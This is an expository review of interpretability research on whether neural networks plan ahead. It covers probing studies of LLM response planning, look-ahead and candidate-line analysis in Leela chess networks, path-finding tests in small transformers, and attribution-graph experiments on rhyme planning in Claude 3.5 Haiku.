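Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead than a few tokens. They trained small probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict six properties of the coming response:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal a story would introduce
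- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the truth

The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and less strongly in their base models. The other four probes beat random guessing in both kinds of model. Probes trained on one set of prompts kept some accuracy on another, and within each family of models, probes did better on larger versions. The probes also estimated the length of the chat models' answers much better than the models did when asked.

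Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan part of their response as soon as they read the prompt. But they always had the model write its most probable token, so the prompt determined the response, and every property of the response was in principle predictable from the prompt. Some of that prediction may not depend on a plan. A teacher can often guess how many steps a word problem takes from the quantities in it, without working out the solution, and a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer whether or not the model has planned one. Beating random guessing therefore doesn't show that the model has a plan. A better baseline would be the accuracy of a probe given only a description of the prompt, or the activations of a different model reading the same prompt.

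Length and number of steps were hard to read in the early layers and easiest to read in the middle layers, so the probes were not just picking up individual words in the prompt. The network had computed something, but what it computed could be an estimate of difficulty as easily as a plan.

The two content properties are more plausible examples of planning. When a model gives a short explanation before choosing among options, it may have the answer before it starts explaining. But that answer also helps it choose the first word of the explanation, so it may be a breadcrumb. The story animal is a better example of planning, because the opening words of a sentence often don't determine which animal will appear. In one example, a story about a car on a highway introduces a parrot. Even here, the story's opening sentence may favour some animals over others.

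Dong and colleagues also applied their probes while the model was writing. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They interpret this as an initial plan, then a phase of local word choice, then a phase in which the context makes the outcome clear. But they had trained the probes on activations from the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model stores the same information differently once it is writing. They did not change the activations to see whether the response changed, and they list the causal role of these representations as a question for future research.

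### Getting from decoding to planning

A better baseline is the easiest addition to a decoding study. The bigram table in *Future Lens* and the randomly initialised chess network of Jenner and colleagues both show how much a probe can recover without using anything the trained model has computed about the future.

A further test keeps the next word the same and changes the word after it. Like the sentence about Madison Square Garden, "The French Quarter is located in" continues with "New", but the word after that is "Orleans" instead of "York". Researchers could patch the activations at "in" from the French Quarter sentence into the Madison Square Garden one. If the model then writes "New Orleans", those activations carried information about the second word that wasn't needed to predict the first. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model could still work out "York" from the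 earlier words in the sentence.

Even a success would not support the second of the five claims, because the present word is "New" in both sentences, so the future word cannot have influenced it. A test of planning needs a case where different future words require different present words, as "accountant" requires "an" and "teacher" requires "a". If the model is planning, replacing the representation of one noun with that of the other should change the article as well as the noun. Researchers have run interventions of this kind on rhymes, in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models.

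One of the rival explanations does not apply to chess, because Leela's policy network computes each move afresh from the board and would not benefit from storing a move for later use. A probe that decodes the player's next move may still have found a by-product, or information that only the value head uses, so researchers need interventions to rule out these explanations in chess too.

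## Following one line of play: Leela's chess network

Leela provided the first strong evidence of look-ahead in a network not built to demonstrate it. Earlier studies had found search-like calculations in small networks that researchers trained on simple tasks for that purpose, whereas Leela's developers wanted a strong chess engine. Jenner and colleagues studied its policy network without external search. They used both a probe and interventions on the same positions, so their results bear on whether Leela uses a later move as well as whether that move can be decoded from the network.

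### Choosing the positions

Jenner's team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles taken from people's games. Each puzzle has only one move that keeps the player's advantage, and comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. Many can be solved by recognising a familiar pattern. Others are too hard for Leela, and if Leela picks the wrong move, researchers can't tell which of the many wrong continuations to look for in its activations. The team therefore kept only puzzles that met three conditions, two of which rely on the same much weaker network that helped them choose the altered boards.

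| Condition | Threshold | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| The weak network misses every move the player has to find | At most 10% probability for each | Removes puzzles that simple patterns solve |
| Leela finds every move the player has to find | At least 50% probability for each | Ensures that Leela's own continuation is the winning one |
| The weak network expects the opponent's reply | At least 50% probability | Leaves one clear line to look for |

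Only 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. The team set the thresholds by inspecting a few puzzles and did not tune them to the experimental results.

The researchers also changed the network slightly. Leela normally receives the last eight positions of a game, and altering this history occasionally changed its output a lot, for unclear reasons. They trained it further to work from the current board alone, and the new version was as strong as the original, both on the puzzles and in games between the two.

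### Altering the boards

To make the altered boards for activation patching, a program generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a non-pawn piece to an empty square. Among the candidates that made Leela stop favoring the right move, it discarded any that lowered the weak network's log odds for that move by more than 0.2. A drop of 0.2 would lower a 50% probability to 45%.

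The right move can also become a worse choice on a candidate board because a better move is available, such as capturing a queen. The program therefore discarded boards that raised the value head's estimate (the chance of winning minus the chance of losing) by more than 0.1. It then chose the remaining board that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the knight checks the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Counting each player's turn as one move, these are the 1st, 2nd and 3rd moves. The rook's check passes through h6, which is occupied on the altered board, so there the sacrifice no longer leads to mate.

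### The square where the rook will land

The policy head scores a move using only its start and end squares, so the researchers guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve. If so, patching h4 should weaken Leela's preference for the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

The square where patching has the largest effect depends on the layer. In the early layers it is h6, because the two boards differ there. In the middle layers it is h4. In the late layers it is g6, because the policy head reads the knight move from that square.

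The same pattern held on average across all the puzzles. Patching the 3rd-move square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, which would take a move from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the 1st-move square. These largest effects averaged 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to 37%. This comparison favors the other squares, because it uses the most influential of 61 squares in each puzzle.

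The effect varies between puzzles. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview, Jenner said that some puzzles show no effect, while in others the probability of the right move often falls from 50% or 60% to about 10%, or much lower. His team looked at some of the puzzles with no effect and could often find a reason, but he accepted that this might not convince readers.

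The squares that pieces start from had little effect, and the researchers do not know why. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found the same in further tests on the same network.

Jenner and colleagues also repeated the interventions with the value head, measuring the log odds of winning instead of the log odds of the right move. The results were very similar, as they expected, because the two heads share the layers where the interventions were made. The same activations can affect both outputs without one output influencing the other, so this result doesn't show that Leela's choice of move depends on how good the future position is.

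### How the information reaches the first move

If the policy head reads the knight move from g6, information stored on h4 has to reach g6 through attention. The researchers therefore patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching one head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other.

In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 weights was the one through which the 1st-move square takes information from the 3rd-move square. In the example, that is the weight from h4 to g6. When the researchers set only this weight to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

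The order of the layers is also consistent with this. The 3rd-move square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the 1st-move square dominates after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues describe L12H12 as moving information "backward in time", meaning from a later move in the game to an earlier one.

L12H12 can't be the only route that carries information from later moves to earlier ones. In most puzzles, removing the weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, and intervening on the head lowered the log odds of winning by 0.49 on average, far less than the effect of patching the 3rd-move square. The researchers expect that other heads also carry this information.

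They also looked for the reverse process, in which the network computes what a piece would do after a future move. Many of Leela's heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. By inspecting these patterns, they found 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. They left out kings, which rarely make the first move in these puzzles, and pawns, whose ordinary moves and captures seem to use different heads. Queens have at most a handful of heads of their own, and the network probably handles them by combining rook and bishop heads.

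A rook on h4 attacks along the h-file, so a rook head could pass information about the future rook from h4 to the king's square. To test this, the researchers blocked the flow of information out of the 3rd-move square in every head that matched the piece making that move. They left open only the connection to the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. They used only puzzles with more than three moves, so that the network still had later moves to work out. This excludes the example puzzle, which ends in mate on the 3rd move.

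The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the same square in heads for other pieces, or a random square in the matching heads, had little effect. The 60% figure doesn't show that these heads matter more than L12H12, because the intervention is much larger. For a rook move, it removes 29 × 63 = 1,827 weights instead of one. The control with knight and bishop heads removes even more, about 3,100, so the number of weights alone doesn't explain the effect. The researchers caution that the piece-movement heads probably also do many simpler things unrelated to look-ahead.

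### Decoding the move

The probe copies the form of the calculation that sets the weights in L12H12. It takes the activations h of the 1st-move square t, which Leela's own output supplies, and gives every square y on the board a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

U and V are matrices that each reduce a square's 768 activations to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score for each of the 64 squares, then converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers trained U, V and the constant c on 70% of the puzzles and tested the probe on the rest. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece comes from.

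Accuracy mostly rose through the layers and peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for the randomised copy. The 92% applies only to the landing square, and only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear continuation. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the analysis on 23,601 solved puzzles selected by the same criteria, and their probe reached 90%. They found similar patterns on puzzles that Leela gets wrong. Because they worked from the original study's code, their replication is a better check on the result than on the method.

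The evidence is weakest on whether Leela uses the information the probe reads. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes Leela play worse, but that other changes to the activations hurt its play about as much. His team also had no result in which adding a direction from the probe made Leela choose a different move. The evidence for a causal role therefore comes from patching, which replaces all 768 activations of a square at once. Probing and patching identify the same square as important, and the simplest explanation is that the square stores the future move. But Leela's choice could still depend on something else stored there, such as whether the opponent controls the square.

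### Mostly sacrifices

The 1st and 2nd moves landed on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as on g6. In the roughly 3,800 selected puzzles where the two moves land on different squares, patching and the piece-movement heads show similar but smaller effects. The result for L12H12 reverses in these puzzles, where removing the single weight has less effect than removing the head's other 4,095. The head may do a different job in these positions.

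Cruz divided the puzzles further by which moves share a landing square. When the 1st and 2nd moves shared a square and the 3rd went elsewhere, L12H12 was the most important head, and patching it reduced the log odds by 0.73. When all three moves landed on the same square, two heads in layer 11 mattered more. No head stood out when the 1st and 2nd moves landed on different squares. Leela may spread the calculation over many heads in those puzzles, or it may depend less on the 3rd move.

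One likely reason for the difference is that a sacrifice loses material at once, so only its follow-up can justify it. When a move already looks natural, the network has less need to represent what comes next, and disturbing the follow-up does less harm. If this explanation is right, Leela does look ahead, but the averages from the selected puzzles overstate how much look-ahead matters in chess generally.

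The researchers never claimed that Leela looks ahead in every position. Jenner, one of the researchers, commented under a post about the study that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary ones. He also reported that the first results, on puzzles without the weak-network condition, were noisy and often small. He told Filan that Leela probably always does some look-ahead, but that it influences the output less when simple heuristics already give the answer. The interventions can't distinguish this from a network that looks ahead only in some positions, because in either case they would show no effect on an easy move.

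The puzzle selection limits how far the finding extends, but it doesn't by itself account for the results. The selection conditions concern which moves the two networks prefer, and nothing in them favours the 3rd-move square over the other 61.

### The opponent's reply

Following a line of play requires considering the opponent's moves too, yet patching the square of the 2nd move, the opponent's reply, has little effect, even in puzzles where it differs from the 1st-move square. Jenner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, they selected puzzles in which the opponent's reply is usually obvious. Second, if patching disrupts Leela's representation of the opponent's best reply, Leela should rate the player's first move no worse than before, so the log odds of playing it need not fall.

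The second reason reveals a limit of the method. Patching measures how much an intervention reduces Leela's preference for the right move, but the opponent's best reply is by definition the one that weakens that move most. Removing that reply from the calculation can therefore make the first move look better. A more revealing experiment would make Leela represent a strong reply that isn't available and check whether the first move becomes less likely.

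Cruz found no group of puzzles in which an opponent's move to a separate square had a significant direct effect, but his probes could partly decode such moves. Jenner's post mentions a head that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, though the team did not examine it systematically. Leela therefore seems to hold some information about the opponent's replies, but the evidence for look-ahead comes from the player's own next move.

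### Copying the search

Leela learned from the results of searches by an earlier model, so it might reproduce what those searches chose without looking ahead itself. It is unlikely to have simply memorised the answers, because Sandmann and colleagues judge that the puzzles they studied, which come from the same Lichess collection, most likely never occurred in training. The training target for the knight sacrifice also contains nothing about what to play after the pawn captures, so the network had to learn for itself to represent h4 at that stage.

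A commenter on Jenner's post raised a more serious version. A network could learn that a knight move to g6 often works when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. The network would need information about h4 to recognise when the sacrifice works, so patching h4 would disrupt its choice of move. The commenter calls this multi-move pattern recognition and argues that the experiments cannot, even in principle, distinguish it from look-ahead.

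Jenner replied that the two differ only in degree. A network might have learned the trick only for these exact squares, or also for its mirror image on the other side of the board, or for rook checkmates along any file, or for any attack that traps a valuable piece. The more cases one mechanism covers, the closer it comes to a general algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle of this range. He took the attention heads, and to a lesser extent the probe, as signs that it uses the same mechanisms in many kinds of position.

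The probe uses the same two matrices for every puzzle, regardless of the pieces and squares involved, so Leela seems to store the next move in a common format. L12H12 also connects the 3rd move to the 1st across thousands of different positions. Separate memorised tricks would probably share less, although a set of pattern recognisers could still use common parts, such as heads that compute which squares a rook can reach. Under the study's definition, a pattern recogniser counts as look-ahead if it represents the rook's next move and uses it to choose the knight move. It is still disputed whether the network could work out a combination unlike any in its training.

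The commenter proposed testing this by training a network to choose moves and predict forced checkmates, while leaving one tactical pattern out of the checkmate training data. The network could still choose the right moves for that pattern. If it looked ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and recognise the mate, while a network that relied on patterns would miss it. Jenner expected the network to predict the mates if the omitted pattern was narrow, but was unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. Success might also be hard to interpret, because the two outputs would share most of the network, so training one could improve the other without any look-ahead.

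Jenner and colleagues do not describe the algorithm that Leela uses. Jenner told Filan that the network might start from an attractive checkmate and find the move that prepares it, or it might go through possible first moves and judge each by its best follow-up, and the experiments fit both explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not study ordinary positions and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

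Cruz later studied whether Leela compares several lines, and also examined longer ones. In his post, Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines. But he points out that a network could instead examine a single promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that looks safe without working out where it leads.

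## Holding several candidate futures at once

Patching a single future square shows that Leela's choice depends on one line of play, but not whether the network holds a second line at the same time, which the third of the five claims requires. Cruz first checked how far ahead a single line reaches, then looked for a second line in the same network that Jenner and colleagues used.

### Deeper into one line

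Cruz labelled each puzzle type by numbering the landing squares in order of appearance. In the knight sacrifice described earlier, the knight lands on g6 (square 1), a pawn captures it there (square 1 again) and the rook goes to h4 (square 2), so the type is 112. If all three moves land on different squares, the type is 123. In an 11223 puzzle, the player gives up a piece on each of two squares, then moves to a third.

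Patching the square of the 5th move, the player's third turn, lowered the log odds of the right first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The size of the effect depended on the last three landing squares:

| Last three squares | What happens | Example | Effect of patching the 5th-move square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
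| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The ordering was the same at the 3rd move. At the 7th move, ACC still had the weakest effect, but AAC and ABC were about equal. Cruz concludes that Leela probably handles future moves with similar mechanisms at each depth rather than a separate rule for each. The effect may be weak in ACC puzzles because the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up share a square, so patching disturbs both, and losing the opponent's reply can make the first move look better.

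The 7th move seems to be near the limit. Patching its square had a small effect in most types of puzzle, and a probe for it did only slightly better than the same probe on a network with random parameters. The way these 2,200 puzzles were selected may also have weakened the result, because Leela had to favour the right moves only as far as the 3rd. In some puzzles it may have predicted a different continuation by the 7th.

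Several attention heads carry information from the squares of later moves to the square of the 1st move. L12H12 carries it from the 3rd-move square and, in some types of puzzle, from the 5th and weakly from the 7th. This head matters most when the line ends in checkmate. L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when there is no mate, and it also connects the 3rd-move square to the 1st in five-move puzzles. A third head, L13H3, plays a smaller part. There are exceptions to this pattern. In 12344 puzzles, for example, L12H12 does not carry information from the 3rd-move square to the 1st, although Cruz's rule predicts that it should.

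### Puzzles with two good lines

To test for a second line, Cruz needed positions in which Leela hesitates between two. He started from 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met these conditions, among others:

- Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%.
- After either first move, Leela gives at least 70% to one reply, and then at least 70% to one follow-up.
- One of the two lines is the principal variation, which is three moves long and does not end in mate.
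- The 1st and 3rd moves of the two lines land on four different squares.

Only 609 puzzles passed, about one in 6,700. He then made altered boards on which both first moves were much less attractive, so that the alteration would not favour either line.

For two lines A and B, patching the 1st-move square of B consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, because the policy head reads B's first move from that square. More interestingly, patching B's 3rd-move square, where its follow-up would land, often raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. This effect was clearest in the types of puzzle where L12H12 matters most.

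Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines of play. The results suggest that it represents two futures, because a change to B's 3rd-move square would not impair a network that followed only A's line. But he reports averages over groups of 36 to 111 puzzles, which would show both effects even if Leela followed only A in some puzzles and only B in others. Separate results for each puzzle would settle whether it represents both lines at once.

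The rise in A's odds is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because it follows from the way the policy head turns scores into probabilities. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves share 10%. If patching lowers only B's score, by 1, the probabilities have to be rescaled to add up to 100%:

| | Before | After B's score falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 63% |
| B | 45% | 23% |
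| All other moves | 10% | 14% |

The log odds of A rise by 0.73, although nothing about A has changed. A better measure would be the odds of A against the moves other than B, which stay at 4.5 to 1 in this example. If patching B's follow-up also changed those odds, information about B would have reached A's score before the output. Cruz reports only the log odds of each first move.

Cruz's results suggest that L12H12 processes the lines mostly separately. Within each line, the head passes information from the 3rd-move square to the 1st-move square, and little information passes between A's squares and B's. The exception is positions in which two different first moves both force mate on the 3rd move. Cruz found no such puzzle in the Lichess collection, so he constructed some by hand. In these positions, L12H12 also connected the 3rd move of one line to the 1st move of the other, which he suggests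 may reflect a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. However, these positions are a poor guide to Leela's usual behaviour, because they may never have appeared in its training and it did not always choose either mate.

L12H12 also attends to the squares of the principal variation in some puzzles where Leela prefers another move. Information about the better line can therefore reach the right square without determining which move Leela chooses.

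Cruz says he cannot tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The objection to the single-line results also applies to two lines, since a network could recognise two familiar tactics in one position and check the squares each depends on. He also notes that patching may miss effects spread over many components.

### A pathway for each move

The experiments on squares and heads show where information matters but reveal little about what that information is. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the whole calculation behind a move. They used BT4, a newer Leela network that also has 15 layers but keeps 1,024 activations per square instead of 768. In a single pass, BT4 solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

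Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a part that processes every square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a sparse replacement for each. At every square, a replacement uses only 30 of its 16,384 features to approximate the original part's output. The features for attention also show which square the information comes from. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an enemy knight stands here" or "an enemy rook defends this square".

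From these features they build what they call a reasoning pathway for a given move:

1. They remove one active feature at a time from the network's activations and measure how much the move's probability changes.
2. They keep the most influential features, 200 for a detailed case and 100 for statistics.
3. They remove each of these in turn and measure how much the later ones change, and they draw a link where the change is large enough.

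The replacements are approximate. They account for more than 60% of the variation in each part's output, and they fit worst for attention in the middle layers. But the interventions take place in the original network, so a poor replacement is more likely to miss a real feature than to produce a false effect.

In the main example, White can give mate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's rook on f7 cannot take it because a black knight on g7 stands in the way. BT4 gave this move only 28.8%. It preferred to capture the knight with a pawn, at 35.8%, and gave 26.1% to another queen capture. Lin and colleagues then changed individual parts of the calculation:

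| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block the bishop's influence on h7 in three attention features | 23.4% |
| Subtract those three features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature "an enemy rook defends this square" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove the g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |

The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the mate, yet its presence makes BT4 less likely to play the move. Lin and colleagues think that the pawn makes White's queen and king look safe and so biases BT4 towards a cautious move. They traced the effect to two later features, one for queen exchanges and one for threats from enemy rooks. But intervening directly on these two features changed the probabilities by less than 4 percentage points, compared with about 62 for the pawn feature. Most of the pawn's effect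 on the choice of move is therefore still unexplained.

### How separate the pathways are

Lin and colleagues compared the pathways of the two highest-ranked moves in many positions, using three measures. One of them, path overlap, is the number of features the two pathways share divided by the number that appear in either. If each pathway has 100 features, an overlap of 7% means they share about 13.

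| Positions | Path overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Confident: the top move leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Close: the top move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

Path cohesion is the average effect that removing a feature has on later features in the same pathway, and path coupling is the average effect on features in the other pathway. Cohesion was 67.1% and coupling 1.8% in the confident positions, and cohesion was also higher in the other groups. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 reasons about its candidate moves in parallel.

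The pathways separate most cleanly in positions where BT4 strongly prefers one move, but these positions are the least useful for finding out whether it weighs alternatives. If one move leads by 80 percentage points, the second can have at most 10% probability, so the two barely compete. Close positions are a better test, and the pathways overlap more there.

The design of the policy head also explains part of the separation. The head reads two squares for each move, the start and the end. Lin and colleagues found that the influential features gather on these squares as the layers progress, and by the last layer nearly all the influence comes from them. Two moves with different start and end squares would therefore probably have different late features, even in a network that only recognised patterns.

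A pathway may also describe only the present board, as it does for the mating move in the example, which ends the game and leaves no later move to represent. Other pathways do contain later moves. For the knight sacrifice on g6, Lin and colleagues found features for the black pawn's control of g6, which makes the capture possible, and for the rook's attack from h4. A feature in layer 14 carries information about the rook's move back to g6. This supports the look-ahead result in a second network, with features that were not trained to predict future moves. But this pathway contains only one line of play for one move, with no rival line.

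### Whether meeting at the output is comparison

If the pathways stay separate until the policy head, the moves compete only there. The head compares them by turning their scores into probabilities, but a pure pattern matcher's policy head does this too, so that comparison doesn't distinguish search from pattern matching.

However, search doesn't require the lines to interact early, so separate pathways are compatible with internal search. The comparing network in the earlier two-move example could compute its two scores separately and compare them only at the end, just as a chess player can calculate one line, then another, and pick the one with the better result.

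The important question is whether each move's score depends on how its line turns out. Lin and colleagues come closest to testing this in their experiment with the rook's defence. When they copy the feature to h7, the network treats the square as if the rook could recapture there, and the queen move becomes less likely. The edit changes how the network represents a consequence of the move, rather than directly changing its preference for the move. But that consequence is only one reply ahead, and a simple rule against putting the queen on a defended square would produce the same result.

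The same position is also evidence against the idea that BT4 scores moves by their outcomes. No result is better than checkmate, so an evaluator that had detected the mate would not rank a pawn capture above it. BT4 rarely makes this mistake, but when it does, an irrelevant pawn is enough to change its choice. That looks more like adding up learned considerations for and against each move than evaluating where the move leads.

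Separate pathways barely affect each other. Unlike in Monte Carlo tree search, a poor result for one move therefore cannot shift computation to the others within a single pass.

Researchers could combine the two chess studies by taking Cruz's puzzles, tracing the pathways for both first moves, and then changing only what the follow-up in line B wins, say a knight instead of a queen. If B's score fell in proportion while the tactic otherwise involved the same squares and pieces, it would be much harder to explain the choice without assuming that the network evaluates outcomes.

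### Unused paths in small transformers

Networks outside chess also keep track of more than one possibility at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents candidate rhyme words before it writes a line, and networks that play Sokoban work on several segments of a plan in parallel. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports a test on small transformers in which the researchers controlled the number of correct answers.

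Its method avoids training a probe for a chosen answer. A compression network instead reduces a large block of activations to a single code from a short list, and learns to reconstruct the activations from that code. In one task this turned about 590,000 numbers into one of 256 codes. The researchers then counted how often each code occurred together with each code for some other quantity, and computed the mutual information:

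I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The result is zero if the codes are unrelated. If each side has two equally likely codes and the two sides always match, it is one bit, using base-2 logarithms. The compression loses a lot of detail, and in the task just mentioned the reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations. The researchers therefore warn against treating the absolute values as a measure of planning, and compare only values from the same setting.

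The researchers first measured how far ahead the activations carried information. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information that the prompt activations shared with the model's later states fell to about a fifth within ten tokens. In the second task, the model had to find a path through a network of points from a fixed start to a fixed goal, given a shuffled list of links. When it had to name two points between the start and the goal, the activations from the list held more information about the second point than the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal.

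Each path-finding problem had two correct paths of equal length and a decoy that left the start but never reached the goal. For example, 1–9–5–2 and 1–3–7–2 might both lead from point 1 to point 2, while 1–4–8–6 ends at point 6. The paths share no intermediate points. For problems the model solved, the researchers tested whether its activations held more information about the correct path it did *not* write than about the decoy. The table gives the ratio of the two amounts, where 1 would mean no difference.

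| Path length | Training objective | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 points | Several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 points | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 points | Several tokens ahead | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratio is above 1 in every case, so the models keep information about a correct answer that they do not give. It is much smaller for the longer paths, but the comparison between lengths is unreliable because the method differs for six-point paths. There are too many of these paths to give each a code, so the researchers measured the information about each intermediate point and averaged the results.

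*Before the Choice* (2026) gives three possible sources for such signals. The model may encode how the points are connected, it may have worked out where each path leads, or the decoding method may have reconstructed the property instead of reading it from the model. In the path-finding task, the first two are hard to separate. A model that works backwards from the goal would mark points on both correct paths, because both touch the goal, and would leave the decoy unmarked. It would then hold two usable paths without deliberately considering two options. The researchers did not alter the activations, so it is also unknown whether the unused path affects which one the model writes.

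The task could not show whether the model scores candidate paths, because the two correct paths are equally good. A version in which one path is longer and only the shortest counts as correct would fix this. Researchers could then edit the activations so that the shorter path appears blocked and check whether the model switches to the longer one.

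## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line: Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, finds its rhymes. They went further than the path-finding study by editing candidate futures inside a commercial language model.

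Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the model starts from possible last words and writes a line that leads to one of them, rather than improvising its rhymes. The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan.

### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a model takes from a prompt to one output token. Its main components are sparse features, which stand in for the model's neurons (the units in the part of each layer that processes every token separately). The team trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the neurons. It has 30 million features across all layers, and each feature can directly influence any later layer.

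The features do not reproduce the neurons' output exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which they cannot interpret. They also do not replace attention, but reuse the attention weights that the original model computed on that prompt. With these two adjustments, the replacement gives the same output as the original on that prompt.

Fixing the attention weights lets the researchers calculate how much one feature influences another, even between different tokens. If a feature has an activation of 4 and the weight connecting it to a second feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the second feature's input. The researchers trace these contributions back from the output token and remove the features and links that contribute little. They then group the remaining features by hand, based on related meanings and similar roles.

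One of the simpler graphs shows why the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate others that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude gave "Sacramento" a probability of 97%. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

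These interventions hold the altered features at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees that effects on other features before that layer match the graph's direct links. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

### The carrot couplet

The main example is a prompt that asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. Taking the most likely token at each step, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

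The researchers expected the graph for "rabbit" to show rhyme and meaning coming together at the end of the line. Instead, important parts of it were at the line break, which is a token of its own. The main route has three steps:

1. Features at the word "it" activate features for the rhyming sounds "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The sound features activate features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line begins.
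3. The features for these words strengthen others at "starving", the last token before the rhyme, which promote "rabbit" as the output.

Other features in the full graph promote words that contain the "ab" sound of "grab".

The features for the candidate words appear to be the same ones that are active when the model reads those words. An active "rabbit" feature is therefore not enough to show a plan, since a line about a carrot could activate it through the topic alone. The topic is a weaker explanation for "habit". When the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyming sound, the features for both words fell below a tenth of their normal strength, so most of their activity depends on the rhyme.

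The location is not enough to show a plan either. Lindsey and colleagues often find that the model stores important information on line breaks, full stops and other punctuation. Features for harmful requests, for example, are often active at the line breaks after a user's message.

### Changing the planned word

The researchers then changed the features at the line break. In some tests, the second line was already written up to "His hunger was like a starving", so only the ending could change. In others, the model wrote the whole second line, and the researchers estimated how often each last word appeared from 500 samples per test. To suppress features, they set them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, usually −10 times. To inject other features, they activated them at 5 to 15 times a reference maximum. The table lists the most likely endings, taken from the figures in *On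 the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

| Change at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Last word when the whole line is free |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, others about 1% each |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
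| Suppress the rhyming sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the rhyming sound, inject an "ee" sound | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

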